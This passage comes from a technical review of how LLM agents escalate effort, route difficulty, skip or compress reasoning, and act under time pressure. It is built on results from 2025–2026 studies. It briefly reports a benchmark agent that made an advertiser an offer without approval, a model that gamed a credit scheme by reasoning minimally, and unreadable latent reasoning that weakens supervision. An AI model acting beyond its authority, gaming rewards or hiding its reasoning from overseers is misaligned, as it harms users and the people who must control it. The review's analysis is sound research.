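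Some of the 28 percent is probably luck, since each response seems to have run once per problem and the small model had two chances while the large model had one. The success rates also leave out the failures that no response fixed, which were more common than the fixable ones. Across all failures, the large model would have solved closer to a quarter. Each problem also involved only one decision after one failure, while an agent may have to recover several times in a run. Still, starting again with a new plan worked much better than repairing the failed code, which supports starting over when an agent escalates.

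### What happens when the check is wrong

All of these results depend on knowing whether the first attempt worked. Sun and colleagues assumed a reliable outside check, and Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to decide when to escalate. Both simulations used the final grader as the check, so the check could never pass a result that the grader would fail, but a deployed agent has to decide whether to escalate without that grader.

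A false pass, in which the check accepts a wrong result, prevents escalation to high effort. Suppose low effort solves 60 percent of tasks and high effort would solve half of the rest. With a perfect check, escalation solves 80 percent and costs $0.65 per task at the earlier prices. If the check passes 30 percent of the wrong results, only 28 percent of tasks go on to high effort, and the success rate falls to 74 percent. One in six of the results that pass on the first attempt is wrong.

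The average cost also falls, from $0.65 to $0.53, so a developer who watches only cost will think the system has improved. People can catch the problem by grading a random sample of first attempts that passed.

The quick edit in the billing example would be a false pass, so the agent would never escalate to the careful run that might have kept the receipt printer working.

False alarms, in which the check fails good work, trigger an unnecessary, expensive second run that may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 on a computer-aided design task. Both missing points came from faults in the checking program, and once the researchers fixed these, all five effort levels scored 31. With the faulty checker, an agent that escalated until it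 got full marks would have moved to the highest level, which cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest, and still failed.

How much to trust a check depends on the kind of work. A test that reproduces a bug is a fairly good check on the fix, but an existing test suite is a weak check on a new feature, and the models in *CoworkerBench* were poor judges of finished work. When only weak checks are available, escalation mostly produces the same results as low effort, at about the same cost.

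### Actions that cannot be retried

In the simulations, the benchmark restores the original files before the second attempt. A harness can do the same for an agent working in a code repository if it saves a copy before the first attempt. But sent emails and most payments can't be undone. In the *CoworkerBench* example, where the agent offered an advertiser a new slot without approval, a second attempt at higher effort could only have apologised for the offer or withdrawn it.

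A second attempt can make things worse. If the first run ordered the wrong part, the second may order the right one without cancelling the first order. If the harness hides the first run's history to give the second a fresh start, the agent won't know there is an order to cancel.

The check therefore has to come before the action takes effect. An agent can draft an email or prepare an order at low effort, and the harness can check it before it goes out and escalate if something is missing. If an action can't be undone and can't be checked beforehand, escalation would come too late, so it makes more sense to use high effort from the start or ask a person to approve the action.

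Escalation also works better when failures are found early. If the first sign of a mistake is a customer's complaint two weeks later, a retry can't simply replace the first attempt, because there is also damage to repair.

### Letting the model choose its own effort

When there is no good way to check whether an attempt failed, choosing the right effort level in advance becomes more attractive. Sun and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They described the task to the model, listed the available levels, and explained that longer thinking takes more time and money but often decides whether a hard task gets solved. They then asked for the lowest level that would still be enough. The model answered in one line without starting the task.

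The models' choices had no consistent advantage over picking effort levels at random. Asking a model to choose cost less than half a cent each time, so the problem was the quality of the choices. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Kimi K3 solved 79.5 percent of the tasks with both its own choices and random ones, and its own choices cost only 3.1 percent less. With 44 or 89 tasks and one run per level, the study could have missed a small advantage, but probably not a large one.

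One reason may be that the description often leaves out what makes a task hard. A ticket that reads "order total is off by one cent" doesn't mention that another function needs the per-item tax. The agent can find that out only by opening the code.

Models also chose badly when they had more information. In *CodeRescue*, general-purpose models saw the problem and the error message, then picked among the three responses without any training for the choice. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 45.3 percent, the same as always letting the small model start again, and cost four times as much. The router that He and colleagues trained did much better, so the failures contained useful information, but the models needed training to use it.

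To see how much better choices could help, Sun and colleagues also calculated the results of a perfect chooser, which picks the cheapest level that solves each task, or the cheapest level of all if none does. Escalation fell short of this, and they describe closing the gap as an open problem. The perfect chooser never makes a failed first attempt on a task it can solve, and it can choose a middle level. On a task that no level solves, it makes one cheap run, while escalation makes two runs.

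Part of that gap cannot be closed, because the perfect chooser also benefits from luck. Suppose a task has a 50 percent chance of success at each of five levels. The perfect chooser sees all five results and picks a success if there is one, so it solves the task 97 percent of the time. Even the best real chooser would solve it only half the time, because it has to pick a level before seeing the results.

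Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Their simulated perfect router, which chose between the small and the large model using difficulty labels from human engineers, saved 17.9 percent, compared with 16.4 percent for escalation. But the labels measured how hard people thought each task was, not whether the small model would solve it. The router sent every medium task to the small model first, although that model solved only 36 percent of them. A router that could predict failures would have saved more.

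### Routers that predict difficulty

Researchers proposed several trained routers in 2026. They did well on questions with a single answer, but there is little evidence about agents.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ODAR*, trained a small program to score each question's difficulty from 24 features of its text. The training target combined how long people take to solve a problem with how often the fast model gets it wrong. Easy questions, about 41 percent of the total, got one call to GPT-5.1. For medium questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the fast answer. For hard ones, Claude wrote five more answers, and the system picked the one the models seemed most certain of. The system averaged 89.6 percent on 23 benchmarks, compared with 79.8 for GPT-5.1 alone, and 2.55 calls per question.

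Much of that gain could come from using two models and picking among several answers. Allocating the same computation at random lowered the results by 8.3 percent, which is better evidence for the router itself. SWE-bench is among the 23 benchmarks, but each task got at most six calls, each limited to 512 or 1,024 tokens, so we can learn very little from it about an agent that reads files and runs tests over dozens of turns.

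*Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty from the KV cache, the intermediate results a model stores for text it has processed. A small classifier turns these results into a difficulty score, and the software switches thinking on if the score is high. One version decides once, before the answer begins, while the other keeps checking and can switch thinking on or off. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 500 maths problems.

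| Method | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 56.8% | 616 |
| Always slow | 61.0% | 4,150 |
| Decide once | 60.4% | 3,963 |
| Keep checking | 57.8% | 727 |

Xing and colleagues emphasise that the second version used 5.7 times fewer tokens than slow mode and lost only 3.2 points. But it scored only one point more than never thinking. A fairer comparison is a random mix of fast and slow answers that uses the same number of tokens. Such a mix would score about 56.9 percent with 727 tokens per problem, and 60.8 percent with 3,963. In all four tests (two models on two sets of maths problems), deciding once came within half a point of a random mix. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues found when models chose their own level. Continued checking beat the random mix in one case, by about 2.5 points, with a DeepSeek model on the harder problems.

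*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the difficulty estimate after every reasoning step, using the model's internal state to predict how much reasoning is left. When little is left, it lowers the probability of words that signal second thoughts, which nudges the model to finish. On maths benchmarks, four open models used 4 to 41 percent fewer tokens and lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy. On programming problems, they used 5 to 16 percent fewer and stayed within a point of their original accuracy. The difficulty estimate mattered, since suppressing those words equally at every step cut one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.0 to 88.4 percent.

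Tu and colleagues ran twelve benchmarks, none involving agents. Their measure may not carry over to agents, because the amount of reasoning left in one turn is a poor predictor of how many turns the task still needs. Their method and the one by Xing and colleagues both require access to the model's internal state, so developers can't use either with a closed model through an ordinary API.

Agents may do better by predicting how much of the project a task touches. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) criticises routing as a one-time choice from a fixed menu. Its alternative, E3, estimates which files, tools and steps a task needs, begins with the smallest plan that could work, and widens the plan only when a check shows that it is too narrow. In the billing example, E3 would start with the function that computes the total and look at the receipt printer only if a check failed.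 Like escalation, it therefore needs a reliable check. The router in *Ares* (2026) did run inside agents, but it sets the effort for each turn instead of the whole task.

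## Agents that choose how much to think at each step

In the billing example, the only turn that needs much thought is the one where the agent decides how to change the rounding and works out what else might depend on it. Running the tests, opening the function and rerunning the tests are routine. But an effort setting for the whole run applies to every turn. In the 20-turn example from the section on costs, slow mode writes 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, or 80,000 in all. If only four turns need that much and the rest need 400, the run needs 22,400 tokens. At 80 tokens per second, the reasoning takes less than five minutes instead of almost 17.

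Later turns can often skip reasoning because the plan from an earlier turn is still in the history. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, tested this on successful runs of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, in two simulated environments. They deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn and had the model choose each later action again four times. The model often chose the same action as before. The remaining reasoning sometimes supported only the next action and sometimes was enough for several more turns.

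This test makes skipping reasoning look a little safer than it is, because the shortened history still contained the original actions, which the model had chosen with full reasoning. An agent that skips reasoning in practice has to build on its own quick choices, including bad ones.

### CogRouter: four levels of depth

In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to choose among four depths of reasoning before each action. Their method, CogRouter, is based on ACT-R, a psychological theory in which human thinking ranges from automatic habit to deliberate problem-solving.

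| Level | Name | What the model writes before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instinctive response | A fixed sentence saying that it has finished thinking |
| 2 | Situational awareness | The current state, the available actions and a reason for choosing one |
| 3 | Experience integration | The same, plus the goal and a reflection on recent actions |
| 4 | Strategic planning | The same as level 3, plus an evaluation of each candidate action |

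On every turn, the model writes a level number, then the reasoning for that level, then the action. In one run, the agent had to find a thermometer and measure a temperature. It planned at level 4 on the first turn, mostly used level 1 to walk between rooms and pick things up, and switched to level 3 at a locked door.

In the first of two training stages, which is supervised, the model learns to write in all four formats. Yang and colleagues collected successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o, picked a level at random for each turn, and had GPT-4o write reasoning at that level for the action it had already taken. About a quarter of the examples were at each level, so the model learned the formats without learning to prefer one. When GPT-4o chose the levels instead, the finished model used level 3 on 92 percent of its turns in one environment and never used levels 1 or 4.

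The second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use each level. The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt a task several times and makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. The reward for an attempt is

$$R = R_{task} \times R_{format}$$

where both factors are either 0 or 1. An attempt earns 1 only if it completes the task and follows the required format on every turn. There is no reward for being brief.

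With ordinary GRPO, the model came to use level 4 on 77 percent of turns. Yang and colleagues say this happens because deep reasoning often appears in successful attempts, and GRPO gives every turn of a successful attempt the same credit, whether or not the reasoning on that turn helped.

CogRouter divides the credit differently. For each turn of a successful attempt, the model writes new reasoning at all four levels while the action stays the same. The training software then measures how confidently the model predicts that action after each piece of reasoning. For level $k$ and an action of $n$ tokens, the score is the average log-probability

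$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid \text{history}, \text{reasoning at level } k, a_{<i})$$

and a score closer to zero means more confidence. The software subtracts the mean of the four scores and divides by their standard deviation to get $\tilde{C}_k$, then gives each level the share

$$g_k = \frac{e^{2\tilde{C}_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{2\tilde{C}_j}}$$

of the credit for that turn. If levels 1 to 4 score −0.05, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.30, their shares are 68, 23, 8 and 0.3 percent. The model therefore learns to use level 1 where it is already sure of the action without any reasoning, which saves tokens even though the reward ignores length.

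This way of dividing credit has two weaknesses. First, dividing by the standard deviation hides how large the differences are, so scores of −0.0005, −0.0010, −0.0015 and −0.0030 would give the same shares, although the four levels are practically tied. Second, the model sees the action when it writes the new reasoning. The score therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to that action, and a high score doesn't show that this level of thinking would have found it. The task reward partly corrects for this, because attempts that think too little and fail lose credit.

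Yang and colleagues divide the credit this way only for successful attempts. When they also divided it this way for failed attempts, the model received the largest penalties for confident mistakes. It avoided these penalties by using level 1 on 83 percent of turns, and its success rate fell to 83.0 percent.

### What CogRouter achieved

Yang and colleagues tested mainly on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores such as heating something and putting it away. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each fixed level of thinking and another that reasoned without any set format.

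| Training | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 76.5% | 357 |
| Level 4 only | 86.5% | 4,641 |
| No set format | 81.5% | 4,069 |
| Four levels, ordinary GRPO | 83.5% | 4,995 |
| CogRouter | 92.5% | 1,739 |

A random mix of the level 1 and level 4 models that used 1,739 tokens per task would succeed about 80 percent of the time. CogRouter did almost 13 percentage points better, so its choices of level helped. Most of the routers in the previous section that choose once per question barely beat a random mix.

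CogRouter's lead over level 4 alone is less certain. It solved 185 of 200 games, while level 4 alone solved 173, and a gap that large would appear by luck about one time in 20. The results may also vary from one training run to the next. Training took about 55 hours, compared with 38 for ordinary GRPO.

On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks, CogRouter succeeded 72.0 percent of the time using 1,543 tokens per task, while ordinary GRPO succeeded 53.0 percent of the time using 3,740. CogRouter used level 4 on 22 percent of first turns and about 7 percent of later ones. Its use of level 1 rose from 49 percent of turns at the start to 95 percent at the end. Yang and colleagues also report that the model used level 4 more on long tasks than on short ones (22 percent versus 8 percent), but their figures for short tasks are the same as their figures for all tasks, so one set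 is probably mislabelled.

Averaged over both environments, CogRouter succeeded 82.3 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 64.0 percent. But CogRouter's small model had trained on thousands of games from the same two environments, while o3 received only a prompt. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of training than for the value of choosing when to think.

### Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning

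At CogRouter's shallow levels, the model saves tokens by writing less. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model do some of its reasoning without words. Normally, a model turns its internal state into a word, then reads that word back before choosing the next one. In latent mode, a small added network turns the internal state into a vector, a long list of numbers, and feeds it back in place of a word. The model does this four times and then acts.

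The agent chooses a mode on every turn. With the history $s$ before it, the agent picks a mode $m$, some reasoning $r$ and an action $a$ with probability

$$P(m, r, a \mid s) = \pi(m \mid s)\,\pi(r \mid s, m)\,\pi(a \mid s, r)$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model, which makes all three choices in turn. In written mode, $r$ is ordinary text. In latent mode, it consists of four vectors, each computed as $z^k = f_\phi(h^{k-1})$, where $f_\phi$ is the added network and $h^{k-1}$ is the model's internal state after the previous vector.

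Training is difficult because nobody knows what the vectors should be. Jung and colleagues have the model solve tasks with written reasoning, keep the successful runs, and replace each piece of reasoning with a latent block. They then train the model to produce the same actions, letting the vectors take any values that lead to them. In a short second step, they assign turns to the two modes at random so that the model practices both.

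Reinforcement learning then teaches the choice. If $f$ is the share of turns in latent mode, the main part of the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.3f & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -0.3f & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

For a question that the agent gets right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p + 0.3f(2p-1)$. If both modes are equally accurate, latent mode therefore raises the expected reward on questions that the agent usually gets right and lowers it on questions that it usually gets wrong. Latent mode can also have a higher expected reward when it is less accurate. For example, if written reasoning succeeds 90 percent of the time, a fully latent run does better as long as it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time. But if written reasoning succeeds 20 percent of the time, a fully latent run has to succeed more than 31 percent of the time to have a higher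 expected reward.

Two smaller terms add a temporary bonus for trying unusual mixes of the two modes and reduce the reward for very long written reasoning.

The table gives the share of correct answers and the average number of generated tokens.

| Test and starting model | Always written | Always latent | Chosen by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-style search questions, 3B model | 38.2%, 154 | 37.3%, 94 | 38.4%, 120 |
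| Web-style search questions, 7B model | 42.7%, 236 | 40.5%, 112 | 41.7%, 133 |
| Tool calls, 4B model | 86.1%, 760 | 88.8%, 87 | 89.2%, 117 |

Most of the saving comes from latent mode itself. Letting the agent choose added 0.4 to 1.2 points over always using latent mode, but used 21 to 30 more tokens. The tool-call test also provides little evidence about choosing from turn to turn, because the model makes all of its calls in a single turn.

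The search agents mostly used written reasoning when they needed a plan. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several linked facts, the 7B agent wrote out its reasoning on 56 percent of first turns and 7 percent of turns from the fifth onward. On Bamboogle, another set of multi-step questions, it instead reasoned more often on the second turn (61 percent) than on the first (25 percent).

Jung and colleagues say that the agent reasons in words more on harder tests, but the evidence is mixed. The agent used latent mode on 83 percent of turns on MuSiQue, where it answered only 18 percent of the questions correctly, and on 84 percent of turns on HotpotQA, where it answered 43 percent correctly.

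Latent reasoning also makes agents harder to supervise. A provider can still read written reasoning that it hides from customers, but nobody can read the four vectors used in latent reasoning. Jung and colleagues recommend written reasoning or extra logging when the stakes are high. They did not test maths or programming, where they expect more written reasoning to help directly.

### Training a model to skip reasoning

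Cheng and colleagues turned their finding about earlier plans into a training method called RACE. Starting from the second turn of a successful run, it deletes the reasoning one turn at a time. After each deletion, it checks the probability the model assigns to the recorded action on that turn and every later turn, and keeps the deletion if none of these probabilities drops much. The model first trains on these shortened runs. During reinforcement learning, the same check runs on the model's own successes, and the model learns to end its reasoning immediately on turns that passed.

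The table compares RACE with the same two training stages without these deletions, all on Qwen3.5-9B. WebShop simulates an online shop, AppWorld simulates a set of phone-style apps, and DeepSearch is a set of research questions.

| Benchmark | Standard training | RACE | Turns without reasoning (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6%, 2,073 tokens | 73.3%, 1,403 tokens | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0%, 2,702 tokens | 53.4%, 535 tokens | 56% |
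| AppWorld | 65.3%, 3,545 tokens | 65.1%, 1,900 tokens | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8%, 2,163 tokens | 35.0%, 822 tokens | 6% |

On DeepSearch, the agent reasoned on nearly every turn but wrote less each time. Frequent reasoning makes sense for research, where each search result brings information that an earlier plan couldn't have covered.

Training that rewards only success seems to bring back long reasoning, even in a model that starts out skipping it, unless something in the method counteracts this. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on shortened runs and then used ordinary reinforcement learning, its reasoning on AppWorld rose from 3,330 to 8,574 tokens per run. CogRouter reports the same drift with ordinary GRPO.

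Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, explain why penalizing length is a poor way to make a model think less. If a short and a long answer are both right, the penalty makes the long one less likely, including the careful steps that made it right, so the model gets worse at hard problems. They instead apply the efficiency reward only to the first token, which selects fast or slow mode, and reward the remaining tokens only for correctness.

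On seven sets of questions, a 7B model trained this way got 62.7 percent right with 1,031 tokens per question. The same model got 57.9 percent with 423 tokens when forced to be fast, and 63.7 percent with 1,569 when forced to be slow. Choosing randomly between the modes, with the same average of 1,031 tokens, would get about 61 percent, so the model's own choices added less than two points. Developers can make the trained model use slow mode more or less often by changing a threshold, without retraining it. But the model chooses a mode only once per question, and Li and colleagues did not test agents.

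### Stopping when the reasoning has settled

Software can monitor a model's reasoning and stop it once the model has an answer, instead of deciding whether the model should reason at all. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that models usually reach a definite answer at the end of their first complete pass through a problem and then mostly repeat themselves. On one competition problem, Qwen3 wrote "perhaps 24" and then reconsidered 16 times without changing its answer.

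Models end their reasoning with a special marker, and Wei and colleagues noticed that this marker becomes more likely to come next as the model settles on an answer. At each sentence, their software ranks the marker among all possible next tokens. It stops the reasoning if the marker is in the top five or has climbed steadily, for example from the top 1,000 to the top 100, top 50 and top 10 over four sentences. The method needs no training, only access to the model's token probabilities.

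On competition maths and GPQA, four Qwen3 models used 24 to 44 percent fewer tokens, with average accuracy changes ranging from −0.8 to +1.5 points. Qwen3-8B's average token use fell from 14,259 to 8,052, while its accuracy rose from 65.2 to 66.7 percent. With a fixed limit that used about as many tokens (8,702), its accuracy was only 56.7 percent, because the limit cut off hard problems before the model had an answer. Some of the improvement came from breaking infinite loops, which had occurred on about 7 percent of one year's maths problems with the largest model.

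Wei and colleagues tested only single questions. In an agent, this kind of stopping could help on a turn where the model has already decided what to do and is only going over it again. But the model may have settled on a wrong answer, like the agent that decides no other function uses the per-item tax. Ending its reasoning there would only make it break the receipt printer sooner.

### Whether this works for larger models

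Most agents in these experiments had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their environments were simple. ALFWorld lists the permitted actions on every turn, so a routine turn means picking one. A coding agent has to write its own edits, and a one-line edit that looks routine can break something elsewhere.

Larger models may already do some of what these methods teach. Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at medium effort on their four benchmarks without special training, and it used fewer reasoning tokens than the trained 9B model on all except WebShop. On AppWorld, it succeeded 91 percent of the time with 1,002 reasoning tokens per run, compared with 65 percent and 1,900 tokens for RACE. They also noticed that several large models sometimes act without explicit reasoning.

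However, some large models use more reasoning. GLM-5.3 succeeded 78 percent of the time on AppWorld with 17,142 reasoning tokens per run. Sun and colleagues concluded that effort acts as a fixed multiplier, which also suggests that strong models still waste reasoning on easy work at high settings. A developer can check for this by recording reasoning tokens for each turn. If the agent writes as much before rerunning a test as before choosing a fix, some of that reasoning can be cut.

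CogRouter learns to think least where the model is most confident in its action. This is risky when the confidence is misplaced, and these environments hardly test that case. An agent that is wrongly confident it has the authority to act, like the one that made the unapproved advertising offer in *CoworkerBench*, would probably treat that turn as routine.

### A router that sets the effort level

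Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its effort level between turns. In *Ares*, a small router based on Qwen3-1.7B reads the history and picks low, medium or high effort for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b before each step. To make training examples, the researchers tried each step of a successful run three times at every level and recorded the lowest level that reliably produced the right action. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the router for successful tasks, with a small penalty for choosing higher effort.

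On the retail part of TAU-Bench, where agents help simulated customers, the agent with the router solved 58.5 percent of tasks and used 4,141 reasoning tokens per task. With effort fixed at high, it solved 54.8 percent and used 8,756 tokens per task, and with effort fixed at medium, it solved 47.3 percent and used 1,198. On the airline part, the agent solved 42.0 percent of tasks with either the router or fixed medium effort, but it used more reasoning tokens per task with the router (2,653 against 1,961).

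Without training, large models were poor at choosing effort levels. gpt-oss solved 40.0 percent of the retail tasks when GPT-5 chose its effort level at each step and 46.1 percent when Gemini 3 Pro did, both below its result with effort fixed at medium. Sun and colleagues found a similar result when models chose one effort level for a whole task.

### What model makers recommend

Anthropic's current models choose how much to reason within the effort setting. *Adaptive thinking*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the model as deciding when and how much to think based on the complexity of each request. AWS says this reliably performs better than a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. This fits Wei and colleagues' results, where a fixed limit did badly, but AWS sells access to Claude, and developers can't tell from its general claim how much an agent will gain.

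Developers can also ask Claude in the prompt to think less often. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that this may lower quality on tasks that need reasoning, and says it is usually better to try lowering the effort level first. The effect of an instruction depends on its wording, while the effort level is a calibrated control.

But one reason to keep the effort level constant within a conversation is that changing it can prevent reuse of the cache. Anthropic writes Claude's effort value into the prompt, so a change between requests invalidates the cache and the model has to process the history again at full price. Claude therefore loses the cache reuse that *Ares* presents as an advantage of changing effort over changing models. The same problem probably affects gpt-oss, which reads its effort level from a keyword in the system prompt, before the rest of the history.

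Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much a change costs. Storing a million tokens in its five-minute cache costs $5, reading them back costs $0.20, and generating a million tokens costs $20. If the cached history has $H$ tokens and the change saves $S$ tokens of reasoning, lowering the effort reduces the bill only if

$$20\,S > (5 - 0.20)\,H$$

or $S > 0.24H$. The change has to save about a quarter as many reasoning tokens as there are tokens in the history.

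At turn 11 of the 20-turn example, the cache holds about 28,000 tokens, so switching from slow to fast mode has to save at least 6,720 tokens to avoid raising the bill. Switching for one turn saves only 3,600, while switching for the last ten turns saves 36,000 and is clearly worthwhile. If a user is waiting, even the one-turn switch may be worth the extra six cents, because it saves about 45 seconds of writing, minus the time the model needs to reread the history.

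Methods such as CogRouter and RACE avoid this problem because the model makes its choice in the text it writes, so the earlier part of the prompt stays the same and the cache still works. The cache also still works when Claude chooses how deeply to think within one effort level.

Changing models partway through has the same drawback as changing effort. Claude Code has a setting that uses Opus to plan and Sonnet to carry out the plan, and Anthropic notes that each switch starts a fresh cache. Switching once or twice per task, when planning ends, is much easier to justify than switching on every turn.

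A developer can reduce the cost further by starting a new conversation at lower effort with only the written plan and the files it mentions, which leaves little history to process again. The plan then has to contain everything else the second agent needs. In the billing example, it should say that the receipt printer uses the per-item tax, because the second agent won't have seen that file.

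## Agents whose surroundings change while they think

In most tests of agents, the surroundings don't change while the model is thinking. A code repository, for example, is the same after 40,000 reasoning tokens as after 40. These tests can measure the time and tokens that slow thinking uses, but an agent can't fail them by being late. In real use, tickets can sell out, auctions can close and callers can hang up while an agent is still thinking.

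### Two kinds of loop

In a conventional test, the loop has three steps:

1. The environment shows the agent its current state.
2. The model reasons for as long as it likes and chooses an action.
3. The environment carries out the action, changes once and returns to step 1.

In a real-time test, the environment runs on its own clock:

1. The environment shows the agent its current state, and the model starts to reason.
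2. After a fixed interval, the environment changes whether or not the model has finished. If an action is ready, the environment carries it out. If not, it applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.
3. The environment shows the new state, and the clock starts again. A model that hasn't finished may still be reasoning about the old state.

Researchers measure time pressure as the number of tokens the model can generate between two changes in its surroundings, so a smaller number means more pressure. At 100 tokens per second and one change per second, the agent can generate 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, between changes. The slow mode in the 20-turn example writes 4,000 tokens per turn, so at this speed its surroundings would change 40 times before it acted.

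Counting tokens keeps the results independent of the hardware, but it leaves out the delay before the first token. If that delay were 1.1 seconds, the same agent would miss the first change before writing anything.

### Reactive and planning agents

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a test built from three simple games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear, and it gets trapped more easily as its body grows. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner who acts independently. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each agent played 32 times per setting.

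The test compares two ways of using a language model. A reactive agent keeps its reasoning short enough to act at every change. A planning agent reasons for as long as it needs, writes a list of actions and carries them out one by one. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, as the reactive agent and DeepSeek-R1 as the planning agent.

With 8,000 tokens per change, reactive agents' average score fell from 0.89 on the easiest game level to 0.15 on the hardest. In one game of Snake, the agent went for the nearest apple, moved into a trap and died three steps later.

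Planning agents did badly under time pressure. The table shows average scores at medium difficulty, including those of AgileThinker, a combined design described below.

| Tokens per change | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Planning agent | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's score falls sharply between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens. While R1 reasons, the game of Snake applies default actions, so the snake keeps moving in a straight line and the plan is out of date by the time it is ready. In the same game, R1 correctly saw that the nearest apple was a trap, but it was still reasoning about a state two steps old.

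The reasoning model R1 performed poorly as a reactive agent when the software stopped it at 4,000 tokens. Its average score was 0.01 because it usually hadn't chosen an action yet.

When the right behaviour fits into a short program, an agent can do its slow thinking once and then act instantly. R1 did better in one game, Freeway, when it wrote a program to play for it. Freeway has so few possible positions that a short program can search all of them, and at 16,000 tokens per change R1's programs scored 0.96. In Snake they scored 0.23 because they looked only a few moves ahead.

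These games were slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 8,000 tokens took around six minutes, and even under the highest time pressure, agents had about three minutes per move. At the 750 tokens per second that OpenAI advertised for Ultrafast, 8,000 tokens would take 11 seconds.

### AgileThinker

Wen and colleagues' design, AgileThinker, runs a planning model and a reactive model in parallel. The planning model reasons without interruption about the state it saw when it began. The reactive model starts near the end of each interval between changes, reads the latest state and whatever the planning model has written so far, and chooses one action. If the surroundings change every 8,000 tokens and 2,000 are reserved for the reactive model, it starts after the planning model has written 6,000.

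The reactive thread can act on an unfinished plan. In the Snake example, the planner's unfinished reasoning already contained the warning about the nearest apple, so the reactive thread turned toward a safer one.

As the games got harder, AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.50, while the reactive agent's fell from 0.89 to 0.15. As time pressure rose, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the planning agent's fell from 0.92 to 0.05. On easy games or with plenty of time, a single agent did as well or slightly better. AgileThinker also generates more tokens than either agent alone, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

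The reactive thread needs enough tokens to read the planner's notes and decide. Performance peaked at about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked, and 500 was too few. AgileThinker also beat the reactive agent in a test with a real clock, where the environment changed every six minutes. It scored 0.88 against 0.24 in Freeway, 0.45 against 0.37 in Snake and 0.89 against 0.57 in Overcooked.

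The design needs a planner whose reasoning another model can read, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' reasoning. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Wen and colleagues could pass on only the finished plan. On medium-difficulty Freeway, the combined agent scored 0.26 at 4,000 tokens per change, compared with 0.12 for the reactive agent alone and 0.05 for the planner alone.

AgileThinker also stops helping when time gets too short. In tests with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hardest levels, its average score was 0.77 at 32,000 tokens per change but 0.39 at 4,000, slightly below the 0.42 of the reactive agent alone.

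### Training a model against the clock

AgileThinker fixes in advance how much of each interval goes to thinking and how much to acting. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* that the model should choose this split itself, because a delay that is harmless in one game position can be fatal in another. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of Frogger (a road-crossing game like Freeway) and Snake. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that CogRouter also builds on, and added three techniques.

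The first approach is to train the model in a game that moves on even if the model hasn't produced an action. If the model is still thinking while its frog is in front of a car, the frog gets hit and the model earns less reward.

The second approach is to add new observations while the model is reasoning. Normally, an agent receives a new state only after it acts. Here, the harness inserts each new state into the model's context as soon as it appears. If a car has moved closer, for example, the model can revise its plan before acting.

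The third is to raise the time pressure gradually. Training starts at 1,600 tokens per change and shortens the interval by a fixed proportion every 40 training steps. At step $n$ of $N$, the interval is

$$\Delta_n = \Delta_{start}\,\rho^{\lfloor n/40 \rfloor} \qquad\qquad \rho = \left(\frac{\Delta_{end}}{\Delta_{start}}\right)^{40/N}$$

With 640 steps and a target of 50 tokens per change, $\rho$ is about 0.81, so the interval shrinks by almost a fifth each time. The model first learns to play well, then to play fast.

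Schneider and colleagues added the techniques one at a time and measured the average reward on Snake, where 1 is the maximum. They tested each version on the kinds of task it had trained on and on one it had never seen.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | New task, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clock | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + training under the clock | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
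| + new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

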